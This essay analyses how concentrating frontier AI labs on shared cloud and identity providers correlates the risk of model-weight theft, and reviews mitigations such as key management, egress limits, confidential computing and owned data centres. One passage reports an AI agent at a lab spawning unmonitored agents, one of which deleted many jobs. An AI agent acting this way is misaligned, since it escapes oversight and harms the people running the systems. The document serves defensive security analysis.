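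The contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic have moved both labs in this direction. At the end of 2023, OpenAI used one provider and Anthropic used two others. If each lab had kept its weights with all of its providers, and q was 1 percent for each provider, the chance that both labs would lose their weights in the same year was about 0.02 percent. OpenAI now has five providers and Anthropic has four, with three in common. Under the same assumptions, the chance is now about 3 percent, roughly 150 times as high. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights only about doubles, from 3 percent to 5.9 percent. The real increase is probably smaller, because a lab need not put its best weights on every cloud it rents.

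Setting s = 1 is also pessimistic. Storm-0558 is known to have reached only email, and many breaches of a provider would not reach a lab's most protected files. Suppose that all four labs share one provider and that a breach has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching each lab. The chance of at least one loss is then 0.01 × (1 − 0.9^4), or 0.34 percent, and the chance of losing all four is 0.01 × 0.1^4, or 0.0001 percent.

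That second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the labs' losses are independent. That might hold for an intruder who has to get through each lab's defences separately, but not for one who steals a key that works for every customer. Suppose instead that one breach in ten reaches every lab's weights and the other nine reach none. Each lab still has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a breach, so s has not changed, but the yearly chance of all four losing them is now 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher. The signing key behind Cosmos DB was closer to this case. A provider that quotes a low average risk per customer therefore tells its customers very little about the risk of a joint loss.

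### How much a second stolen model matters

Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse four thefts are than one. An attacker who wants to run a frontier model without its developer's safeguards needs only one set of weights. The leading models can do many of the same things, so a second set would add less than the first. If almost all the harm comes from the first theft, sharing a good provider is better, because the chance of at least one theft is 1 percent instead of 3.94 percent.

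Later thefts can still add harm. Each company loses its own investment, whatever has happened to its rivals. A thief with several labs' weights could study each model in private for weaknesses and exploit those weaknesses in the versions the public relies on. A government hoping to stay ahead of a rival state might keep some of its lead after losing one lab's model, but would have none after losing them all.

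The harm also depends on which model is stolen. With separate providers, a single breach may expose only the weakest of the four labs, whereas a breach of a shared provider always exposes the strongest. If only the theft of the best model matters, sharing a provider makes no difference, because that model has a 1 percent chance of being stolen either way.

*Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) assumes that the distress of a financial firm's clients rises with the square of the amount stolen. If the same were true of weights, four simultaneous thefts would be sixteen times as bad as one. The table below applies each of these views to the example, counting the harm of a single theft as 1.

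| Arrangement (q = 1%, s = 1, illustrative) | First theft does all the harm | Only the best model counts | Each theft adds equal harm | Harm rises with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab on each of four providers | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| All four labs on one provider | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Every lab on all four providers | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.158 | 0.630 |

For misuse by a single attacker, the square rule seems too steep, since four similar models would hardly make someone sixteen times as dangerous as one would. The rule is easier to defend for competition between states, where losing the whole lead could be much worse than four partial losses. In either case, keeping every lab's weights on every cloud is never better than the alternatives and is usually worse.

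### Failures that come together

The one-in-a-hundred-million figure is the least believable number in the example. It comes from multiplying four probabilities as if the providers had nothing in common. When a single event can produce several failures, known as a common-cause failure, multiplication gives far too small an answer. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, recall the 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data centre, where some customers' backups were in the building that burned down.

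Even a very rare common cause can make losing all four labs' weights far more likely than independent breaches would. Suppose that in one year out of 10,000, a flaw in something all four providers use lets one intruder into all of them. The chance of losing all four labs' weights that year is then about 0.01 percent, ten thousand times the original figure, even though each lab still has a provider to itself. The Nvidia toolkit flaw of 2025 was a shared weakness of roughly this kind, though harder to exploit everywhere at once.

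A shared identity provider could have a larger effect. Suppose the four labs rent from four different clouds but sign in through one identity service, which also has a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious breach. If a breach there opened all four labs' storage, the chance of losing everything would return to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one loss would rise to 4.9 percent. The labs would then risk both the frequent single thefts that come with separate clouds and the joint theft that comes with a shared one.

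Even providers that write all their own software may make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, a computer runs every version, and the majority answer is used. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and ran every program on the same million random cases.

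Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Their individual failure rates imply that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. They failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. Attending the same university did not explain this, because the shared faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same hard parts. For instance, more than one student overlooked one of the ways in which three points can form a straight line.

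Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment shows that separate development does not justify multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, though diversity may still be useful, since most failures affected only one program.

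Cloud providers resemble the students in some ways. Their engineers write separate control planes but face the same hard problems, such as checking which tenant a token belongs to and retiring old keys without causing an outage. They may also come to rely on the same tools. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If several providers used the same model to write their security checks, its common mistakes could appear in every provider's checks.

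Insurers care about this question because they stay solvent by holding many policies that do not all pay out at once. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation inside a firm, where one attack stops many of its computers, from correlation across firms, where one attack hits many policyholders. The paper argues that correlation across firms affects what insurers charge and whether they offer cover at all, and finds that the pattern of correlation differs between types of attack. An employee who leaks his own company's files harms one policyholder, while a forged token that works in any tenant could harm thousands.

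More recent models treat cloud failure similarly. Lopez and Nkameni separate an insurer's losses in ordinary years, when customers suffer separate interruptions and the usual statistics apply, from those in stressed years, when a provider fails for all its customers at once. Their example has 5,000 hypothetical small businesses and five providers, and assumes that failures at different providers are linked through shared software, network dependencies and common authentication systems. Two of the providers have yearly failure chances of 36 and 22 percent, which would give an 8 percent chance of both failing if they were independent. Lopez and Nkameni instead use 16 percent, which they chose as plausible rather than estimated from data. Their model covers interruption, not theft.

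In the model, the insurer tends to favour the provider that fails most often. Premiums rise with expected losses, so unreliable providers bring in more money in ordinary years but can leave the insurer badly exposed to one of them in a stressed year. AI labs, by contrast, rely on the same few providers because processors are scarce.

None of this research gives a safe level of concentration. Geer's 2005 column came closest, citing simulations by Sean Gorman of George Mason University. Gorman found that conditions worsened sharply once a single platform made up 43 percent of the machines communicating with one another, a figure not far from the 50 percent cap in the 2003 report. He had described simulations of different levels of diversity in *Diversity as defense* (2004), a message to a network operators' mailing list that also asked whether cost or a lack of competing products was the main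 obstacle to diversity.

A threshold like the 43 percent figure makes sense for a worm, which dies out if too few of its neighbours are vulnerable and spreads widely if enough are. It does not apply to an intruder in a cloud provider's control plane. In the worked example, the risk of a joint theft exists as soon as two labs share a provider.

### The case for putting labs together

The best argument for concentration is that a large provider may be much harder to break into than a small one. The calculations so far leave this out because they use the same q for every provider.

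Ken Birman and Fred Schneider made a version of this argument to the US Air Force, which planned to run almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. They held a workshop with experts in October 2007. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) gives the findings, which distinguish three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a system's setup, technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the access that other machines grant it.

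The workshop's participants believed that configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness, though they had no data to confirm it. They proposed a single configuration built by experts, a remedy Schneier also came to favour. They added that diversity gives an attacker more choice of where to begin. If the machines in a network trust one another, the attacker needs to break into only the weakest. The workshop report therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard desktop, provided that it added automated diversity. Birman and Schneider defended the same combination in 2009.

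Their argument applies fairly well to clouds. The neocloud tests of 2026 found many misconfigured settings and outdated programs, errors that expert staff and uniform management should prevent. Central repair is also faster, as Microsoft's three-day fix for Entra showed. A large provider can also learn from more attacks. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) makes this point about antivirus companies, which recognise new malicious programs sooner when they have more users. Similarly, a hyperscaler that detects an intruder at one customer can look for the same signs at all the others.

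According to the workshop report, once a monoculture has removed the easy mistakes, attackers turn to flaws in the shared software, and a uniform system makes each of those flaws more valuable. Birman and Schneider were therefore wary of using virtual machines to consolidate servers, because an intruder who defeats the program separating the virtual machines gains control of every server it hosts. They also wrote that nobody yet understood the risks of having hundreds of thousands of users depend on a few data centres. Cloud companies have gained a great deal of experience since then, but mostly with customers less attractive to spies than AI labs are.

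A richer target also draws more attempts, which can cancel the benefit of better defences. Geer, Jardine and Leverett point out that a well-defended hub may still fall if attackers try often enough. By Geer's formula, if a provider faces ten serious attempts a year and stops 99.9 percent of such attempts, its yearly chance of a breach, q, is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 percent. If holding four labs' weights attracts forty attempts a year, the provider has to stop 99.975 percent of them to keep q the same.

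Attackers can also put more effort into each attempt. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a hacker decides how much to spend after seeing how well a platform protects its clients' assets. If R is the value of what he could steal and S is the platform's level of security, their equations imply that a hacker who maximises his profit succeeds with probability 1 − S/R. When S is at least as large as R, he does not attack. A platform with S at 99 percent of R has a 1 percent chance of a breach. If the assets become four times as valuable and security stays the same, the chance rises to about 75 percent. These figures are not a forecast, since real attackers cannot see S or R so clearly, but they show how badly a fixed q can mislead when labs crowd onto one provider, because the crowding itself may raise q.

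The platforms in that model do respond by spending more on security. In large markets, a single big platform suffers fewer successful attacks than two smaller ones. Its clients are still worse off, because the platform charges more for the extra security than it is worth to them, and one breach can take everything they have there. Brolley and colleagues prefer smaller platforms with a minimum level of security. Part of their reasoning does not apply to AI, because a client who splits an order between two platforms loses only part of it in one breach, while a lab that uses two clouds usually puts a complete copy on each.

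The model also assumes that a platform loses only its fee when a thief takes a client's assets. Similarly, a lab's weights may be worth far more than the profit a cloud provider would lose if the lab left. But a large provider also has a reputation to protect with its other customers, and its security failures draw government attention that smaller companies seldom receive. After the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on the 2023 email intrusion, the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on Microsoft's security practices.

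Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a large provider deserves its reputation. The Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities from many countries, warned in *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019) that reliance on a few outside suppliers may leave banks and their supervisors less able to assess the service they receive, though it saw no immediate danger to financial stability. A lab may likewise have to choose the supposedly safer provider without knowing whether it is safer.

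### What if the small providers are weaker?

Suppose the large shared provider has a q of 1 percent, and the four labs could instead move to four separate smaller providers that fail independently, each with a q of 3 percent. The chance of at least one loss in a year would rise from 1 percent to 11.5 percent (1 − 0.97^4), and the expected number of losses would triple, from 0.04 to 0.12 a year. The chance of losing all four in one year would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1.2 million.

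Moving to the smaller providers would increase expected harm under most of the views above. Expected harm would be almost twelve times as high if the first theft does all the harm, and three times as high if each theft adds equally or only the best model counts. The move reduces expected harm only under the square rule, from 0.160 to 0.131, and only while the small providers' q stays below about 3.6 percent. A government that fears a total loss above all else might still accept many more ordinary thefts to prevent a rare joint one.

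Computer simulations support this caution. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, modelled attacks on networks whose computers ran different mixes of software. Diversity did not always help, because the result depended largely on how secure the alternatives were. Assuming that the alternatives had independent flaws also overstated how hard an attack would be. There may also be few alternatives. Bradner (2004) estimated that using ten unrelated suppliers of operating systems would cut an organisation's exposure to any one flaw to about a tenth, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. AI labs have little more choice of cloud and identity providers.

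*Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), a study for the European Union's securities regulator, compares the risks of a shared cloud provider and separate systems in a model of 20 firms that settle trades through a clearing house. It counts an event as systemic if the same three firms are down together for at least two hours. From public outage records, it estimates that a cloud service breaks down less than a third as often as the systems it replaces, though it takes longer to repair. Systemic events are still around a thousand times more likely with the cloud, because its failures hit many firms together. When the minimum duration is raised to eight hours, the cloud needs practically perfect reliability to match the risk of separate systems.

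VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* describes the same trade-off in finance, with greater stability in the short and medium term but a higher chance of catastrophe. The four labs in the example face a similar trade-off. If four separate providers each have a 1 percent chance of being breached, a single shared provider makes theft from at least one lab less likely as long as its q is below 3.94 percent. To make theft from all four labs as unlikely as it is with separate providers, its q would have to be one in a hundred million, which no organisation could achieve or demonstrate.

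A second cloud, the remedy in the financial model, does not protect secrecy. When every firm in the model had a second cloud ready to take over, the risk fell to about the level without clouds, as long as the clouds failed independently. Asensio and colleagues also found that firms might not pay for a second cloud unless a regulator required it, because much of the benefit goes to others. If a regulator required the same of AI labs, they would have fewer outages, but a thief could steal their weights from more places.

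### Why nobody knows q

The calculations above use 1 percent and 3 percent because those numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. No one has credible figures to replace them, and more diligent research would solve only part of that problem.

There is too little experience to estimate q. Even if the three hyperscalers had each run for 20 years without a breach that reached a customer's most valuable files, those 60 provider-years would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any q up to about 5 percent. Ruling out a q above 1 percent would take about 300 provider-years without a breach.

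The estimate also depends on which incidents count. The theft of a signing key in 2023 was a serious breach of a provider, but the intruders are known only to have read email. Excluding it leaves no incidents in those 60 years, and including it gives a rate of 1.7 percent a year. Adding the flaws that researchers found in Entra and Cosmos DB raises the rate to 5 percent. Each of these choices is defensible, but none of the counts would include an undetected theft of model weights.

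Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones even when the records are complete. As Schneider notes, a state with skilled hackers will not use its best methods while simple ones still work, so we can learn little from today's intrusions about what the same state could do later. Models have also become much more valuable in a few years. If q depends on how badly someone wants what a provider holds, an estimate of q from 2020 would not apply in 2026, and one from 2026 may not apply once another lab starts using the provider.

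The very small probabilities are even harder to check. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft software needs, or show that separately written versions fail independently at those rates. Cloud and identity providers also face attackers who study them for weaknesses, which aircraft software does not. The one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing four labs through four providers depends on assumptions that nobody could test.

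Lopez and Nkameni consider the probability of a catastrophic cloud failure impossible to evaluate accurately, so they assume that a provider has failed and ask how much the insurer would lose. A government could do the same for AI by assuming that an intruder has taken over a given provider and asking which labs' weights the intruder could copy. It would need to know where the labs keep their models and how they sign in, which is confidential but possible to find out.

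The chance that a breach reaches the weights, s, is also easier to investigate than q. A lab can find out whether its provider could decrypt the weights without the lab's help and how many copies a single administrator's account can open, and it can change both. In the example, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 cuts the expected number of losses by 90 percent when labs share a provider, whatever q is.

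## Technical measures that limit what a provider breach exposes

A lab can limit what an intruder gains by breaking its provider's sign-in system, even though it cannot repair that system itself. To steal a model through a cloud, the intruder has to gain control of the storage that holds the weights, obtain a readable copy, and move a very large file out before being stopped. Labs have defences against each step, but many that work well against a thief with an employee's password work less well against someone who controls the provider's software.

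### RAND's security levels

Many of these defences appear in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, based largely on interviews with 32 experts. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. These are the top three:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures required | Independent layers of defence |
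|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage for weights, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing when available | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

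RAND wrote its security levels (SLs) for AI labs, not their cloud providers. At SL3, a lab's cloud network, if it uses one, should be secure, and its suppliers' security should match the lab's own. At SL4, a lab should rely on hardware rather than software assurances at critical points. A provider's control plane is software, so a lab that depends on it to prevent unauthorized access to model weights would presumably fall short of SL4, however careful its own staff are.

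In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's security levels reflect informed opinion rather than test results, and its experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Other groups have since tried to turn the levels into detailed standards. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip companies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Two months later, the programme of a workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included both that work and a RAND standard for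 SL3. According to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST also published its own draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats to data centres built for AI and gaps in their security.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on model weights. They are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. In its August report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand such attackers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's policy nevertheless recommends SL4 for the whole industry, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

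### Separate sign-ins and second approvers

If production systems have a separate sign-in, an intruder who gets into the staff directory can't use it to reach the model weights, unless both sign-ins depend on the same faulty identity provider. The lab has to maintain a second set of accounts and devices, and the separate sign-in is somewhat inconvenient for engineers.

Anthropic has added rules that make stolen credentials harder to use. Only approved devices can sign in to systems that contain model weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Its systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a token copied from an engineer's laptop should not work on the thief's own computer. These rules would hinder an intruder like Storm-0558, which reused a Microsoft engineer's token in 2021. They would protect less against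 a flaw in the provider's own checks, such as the one Mollema found in Entra.

Another safeguard requires a second person to approve access. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's authorisation. The permission is temporary. These requirements make it less likely that someone could steal the weights with one hacked account, or that one dishonest employee could steal them alone.

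But an intruder who can act as any user in a tenant might make the request under one name and approve it under another. To prevent this, the approver's hardware key could sign the approval itself, and a system outside the identity provider could check that signature. It isn't publicly known whether any lab does this. Human approval also does little to protect automated access to the weights, because the programs that serve a model have to load them without waiting for approval each time.

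How much these measures burden a lab depends on how many people need the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab could not protect its weights unless it cut that number to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A software interface can help by letting researchers run and study a model without being able to copy it.

An incident in April 2026 shows the value of such an interface. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which let them query the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic said nobody had accessed the weights. Anthropic could end the contractors' access by cancelling the key, which would not have stopped them from using a stolen copy of the weights.

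### Where the encryption keys are kept

Encryption helps against a provider-level intrusion only if the intruder cannot also get the key. Large systems usually encrypt the weights with one key and then encrypt that key with a second one, which never leaves a key management service. Programs that need the weights use the service to decrypt the first key. To steal the weights, an intruder therefore has to get permission to use the second key.

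Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic with an AI security company, compares three places to run the key service.

| Location of the key service | What an intruder who controls the cloud provider could do | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Bypass the access policy and decrypt the stored weights | Least work |
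| A machine the lab controls, perhaps at another provider | Copy the encrypted files, but not decrypt them without deceiving or breaking into the key service | The lab must build the service and protect the connection to it |
| Inside a hardware-protected area on the provider's machines | Copy the encrypted files, but not decrypt them without defeating the hardware or the software in that area | Hardest to build, partly because these areas often have no permanent storage |

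The provider's own service is the most convenient but gives the least protection against the provider. It also leaves the lab exposed if an intruder takes over the lab's administrator account, since an administrator can usually change who may use a key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third arrangement.

If a lab stores its encrypted files with one provider and the key with another, a thief must break into both to get the model. If each provider independently has a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious breach, as in the earlier example, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.01 percent. Storing a full copy with each provider would instead raise the thief's chance of getting one to 1.99 percent. The drawback of separating the key from the files is that the lab cannot load the model when either provider is down. The calculation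 covers only the stored files, not the machines running the model.

Key management takes continuing work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording each use of the key, and for the riskiest models they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. When a lab finds a flaw in old software, it must also withdraw that software's permission. Otherwise an intruder could bring back the flawed version, and the key service would still trust it. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when its systems still accepted a consumer signing key two years after the key's planned retirement.

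A thief may also keep encrypted files in the hope of getting the key later. The delay gives the lab time, and a stolen model loses some of its value as newer ones surpass it, but changing the lab's keys does not protect the copy the thief already has.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on expert interviews, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that their size makes them harder to smuggle out over a network. A lab can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

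Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. Copying them at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days. A thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, would still need more than four and a half days.

Ordinary answers need much less capacity. A token, the piece of text a model produces at each step, takes about four bytes in English, so 10 megabits per second could carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second before overhead. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, and labs also have to move backups, training data and models.

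Multi-cloud contracts make the limit harder to keep. To send a new model to another provider, a lab has to move the whole file, which looks much like a theft. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take the same 18.5 days, so the lab has to allow faster transfers on certain routes, and an intruder will look for those routes. In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as work still to do.

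Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data that month and called them preliminary. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the model weights before anyone noticed. By February 2026 the limits were first on its list of controls. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also begun to block outgoing connections without explicit approval and kept some of its technology on isolated computers.

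A limit on copying speed helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. Storm-0558 was in Exchange Online for about a month before the State Department caught it, long enough to finish the 18.5-day copy. Anthropic's monitoring has missed at least one serious event. According to rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that no monitoring covered. Anthropic discovered them only after one deleted a large number of jobs. A program that only copied files would not have caused that disruption.

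The limit also protects less against an intruder inside the provider, because it usually applies where data leaves the lab's own network. Someone who controls the cloud's storage system might copy the files to another customer's account without crossing that boundary, or change the setting that imposes the limit. Anthropic uses the cloud's policies to stop anyone from writing weights to unapproved storage, but the provider enforces those policies. This is presumably one reason RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware.

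Size-based limits also don't protect smaller secrets. In a follow-up report, RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and are much harder to contain.

### Fewer copies

RAND's second security level already requires a lab to gather its weights into a small number of monitored systems, because protecting one copy well doesn't help if a thief can take another. The weak point can be a backup, a test machine or an old cloud region, and every extra cloud adds to the chance of a theft.

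Hosting models with fewer cloud providers takes little engineering but would hurt a lab's business considerably. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it supplied separate versions for Amazon's secret and top-secret government clouds. Withdrawing from one of these providers would mean losing customers or capacity. Anthropic says it requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including logs, penetration tests and approval for access. But according to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that attackers have more places to target as it adds computers at providers whose security varies in maturity.

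A lab can use several clouds but keep its best model off some of them, as Anthropic keeps Fable 5.2 off Microsoft's machines. The older models' weights on those clouds would still be worth stealing, though perhaps not to a state that wants to match the frontier.

### Confidential computing, step by step

The measures so far do not protect the weights while a model runs. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider can read anything in memory, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges. Cohere is a Canadian AI developer. Confidential computing uses hardware to seal off part of the machine from its operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that works roughly as follows:

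1. The lab encrypts the weights and gives the provider only the encrypted files.
2. A machine at the provider starts a protected area, whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. As it starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a new public key. This signed proof is called an attestation.
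4. The lab's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key, so that only the protected area can open it.
6. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts to answer requests.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same sequence for its processors, in which the host can run the service but cannot read the model.

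Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). Protecting the graphics processor alone may not be enough, because the server's main processor also handles the weights in readable form and so needs a protected area too. Another design sends encrypted weights straight to the AI chip, which decrypts them itself. Large models run across many chips, but the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the connections between them. It also does not cover training.

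If the system works, an intruder who takes over the cloud's control plane can stop the lab's machines or copy its encrypted files, but cannot read the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims this protection against anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or network. The protection does not cover faulty software inside the protected area, a compromised administrator of the key service, or side channels, which are clues such as timing that a running computer leaks.

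The software inside the protected area therefore becomes the target. It has to decrypt the weights and communicate with the outside world to answer questions, so one bad update could let it send the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and the provider both inspect its source code. Each should then build the program and compare the results, because either one building it alone could insert hidden code. Engineers also lose their usual debugging tools, since anything that lets them look inside would help an intruder too.

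RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND did not think it was ready for production. Cohere now sells Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models inside protected virtual machines, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Amazon's Bedrock software also produces signed measurements of what it is running. Anthropic has moved more slowly in public. In February 2026 it listed a study of confidential computing for the whole development of a model as a possible research project, but in April it chose two others, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. Confidential computing is not among the ten controls in its February report.

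### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack required someone with access to the machine to put an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypted the memory's contents, but the encryption either revealed when contents repeated or failed to detect when someone replaced new contents with old. TEE.fail had the most serious result. It recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations, which let the researchers pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including to Nvidia's system for graphics processors.

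An intruder who has broken into a provider over the internet can't attach a device to a server without help from someone in the building, such as a technician or a dishonest contractor. But keys taken from one processor can be useful elsewhere. If a lab's key service accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker could buy one, extract its keys at home and use them to forge a proof. The lab can make this harder by accepting only chips it knows are in its provider's data centres.

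Intel, AMD and Nvidia all say that their confidential computing products are not designed to stop physical attacks. RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, require protection against such attacks, so buying today's confidential computing is not enough for a lab to meet SL4. It does make theft much harder for a remote intruder, and a provider breach is more likely to be remote than physical.

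### A shared dependency on chip makers

With confidential computing, a lab relies less on its cloud provider but more on the very few companies that make the chips and check the proofs the chips produce. Cohere, for example, uses Intel or AMD processors and an attestation service that Intel runs. A lab that spread its models across Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still depend on Intel's and Nvidia's proofs in all three clouds, and its rivals could depend on them too.

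Someone who stole a chip maker's signing key could then forge attestations that the key services of several labs on several clouds would accept, much as attackers used one Microsoft key to open mailboxes in 22 organisations. The thief would also need the encrypted weights and a way to contact each lab's key service, but someone who had already broken into a provider might have both. An attestation service can also fail by accident, which might leave labs that rely on it unable to start new machines.

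If different companies make the main processor and the AI chip, requiring proofs from both would force an attacker to defeat two systems. The two may not be fully independent, though. In TEE.fail, a weakness in the main processor helped the researchers get around Nvidia's protection. Amazon designs the hardware for its Nitro system and signs the proofs itself, so a lab that uses Nitro shares fewer dependencies with customers of other clouds but still has to trust Amazon.

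### Owning the data centre

A lab can also avoid cloud providers altogether by using its own data center, where it can run the control plane, keep the keys and exclude other customers. Outsiders then can't rent adjacent machines, and a flaw in Azure's or Amazon's access system gives an intruder no direct authority over the lab's storage. This is the clearest benefit of ownership for reducing the risk that one breach exposes many labs.

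The lab still depends on suppliers, however. It will probably buy processors, drivers and network cards from Nvidia, and it may use the same identity provider as before. Contractors build and repair the site. In an analysis reported by SecurityWeek, Lava Labs warned that new AI data centres often accept less suitable processors with weaker isolation because processors are scarce. A lab that hurries to open a data centre may have less choice of equipment than a hyperscaler with long-standing suppliers.

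The lab also takes over jobs that a cloud company has years of experience with, such as guarding data centres and updating the small management computers in each server. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for physical security and for the security of its basic computing platform, explaining that both matter more as it builds data centres and rents more bare-metal machines. If a lab does these jobs worse than Google would, it trades a small chance of having its weights stolen along with other labs' for a larger chance of losing its own.

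A company that owns a site may still share it with others. SpaceX rents capacity in Memphis to xAI's rivals, and Google DeepMind's parent sells computing to the public. Anthropic Direct is an intermediate case, since its sites will be dedicated but partners will manage them.

The most secure design gives up much of the flexibility that labs rent clouds for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that meet SL5 but run only finished models, so they would not protect a model during training. They would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted access. RAND believes proven technology is enough to build them today, a change from its view of SL5 two years earlier. It recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials.

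In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built and tested prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about these measures comes from the companies that use or sell them. The available checks cover some parts much better than others.

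| Measure | What the company has announced | What an outsider has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ban on staff access to Nitro machines | In service, and included in its contract terms | NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design for Amazon and reported in 2023 |
| Anthropic's general security programme | In operation | Auditors have certified it under several standards, including ISO 27001 |
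| Anthropic's stronger controls on weights | In operation since May 2025 | Outside experts reviewed the initial design and suggested improvements |
| Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | In operation, "preliminary" in May 2025 | No published test of the limits |
| Anthropic's isolated systems for running models | Prototypes built, use planned | No published test |
| Confidential computing on Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips | On sale | Academic researchers have defeated some protections with physical access |

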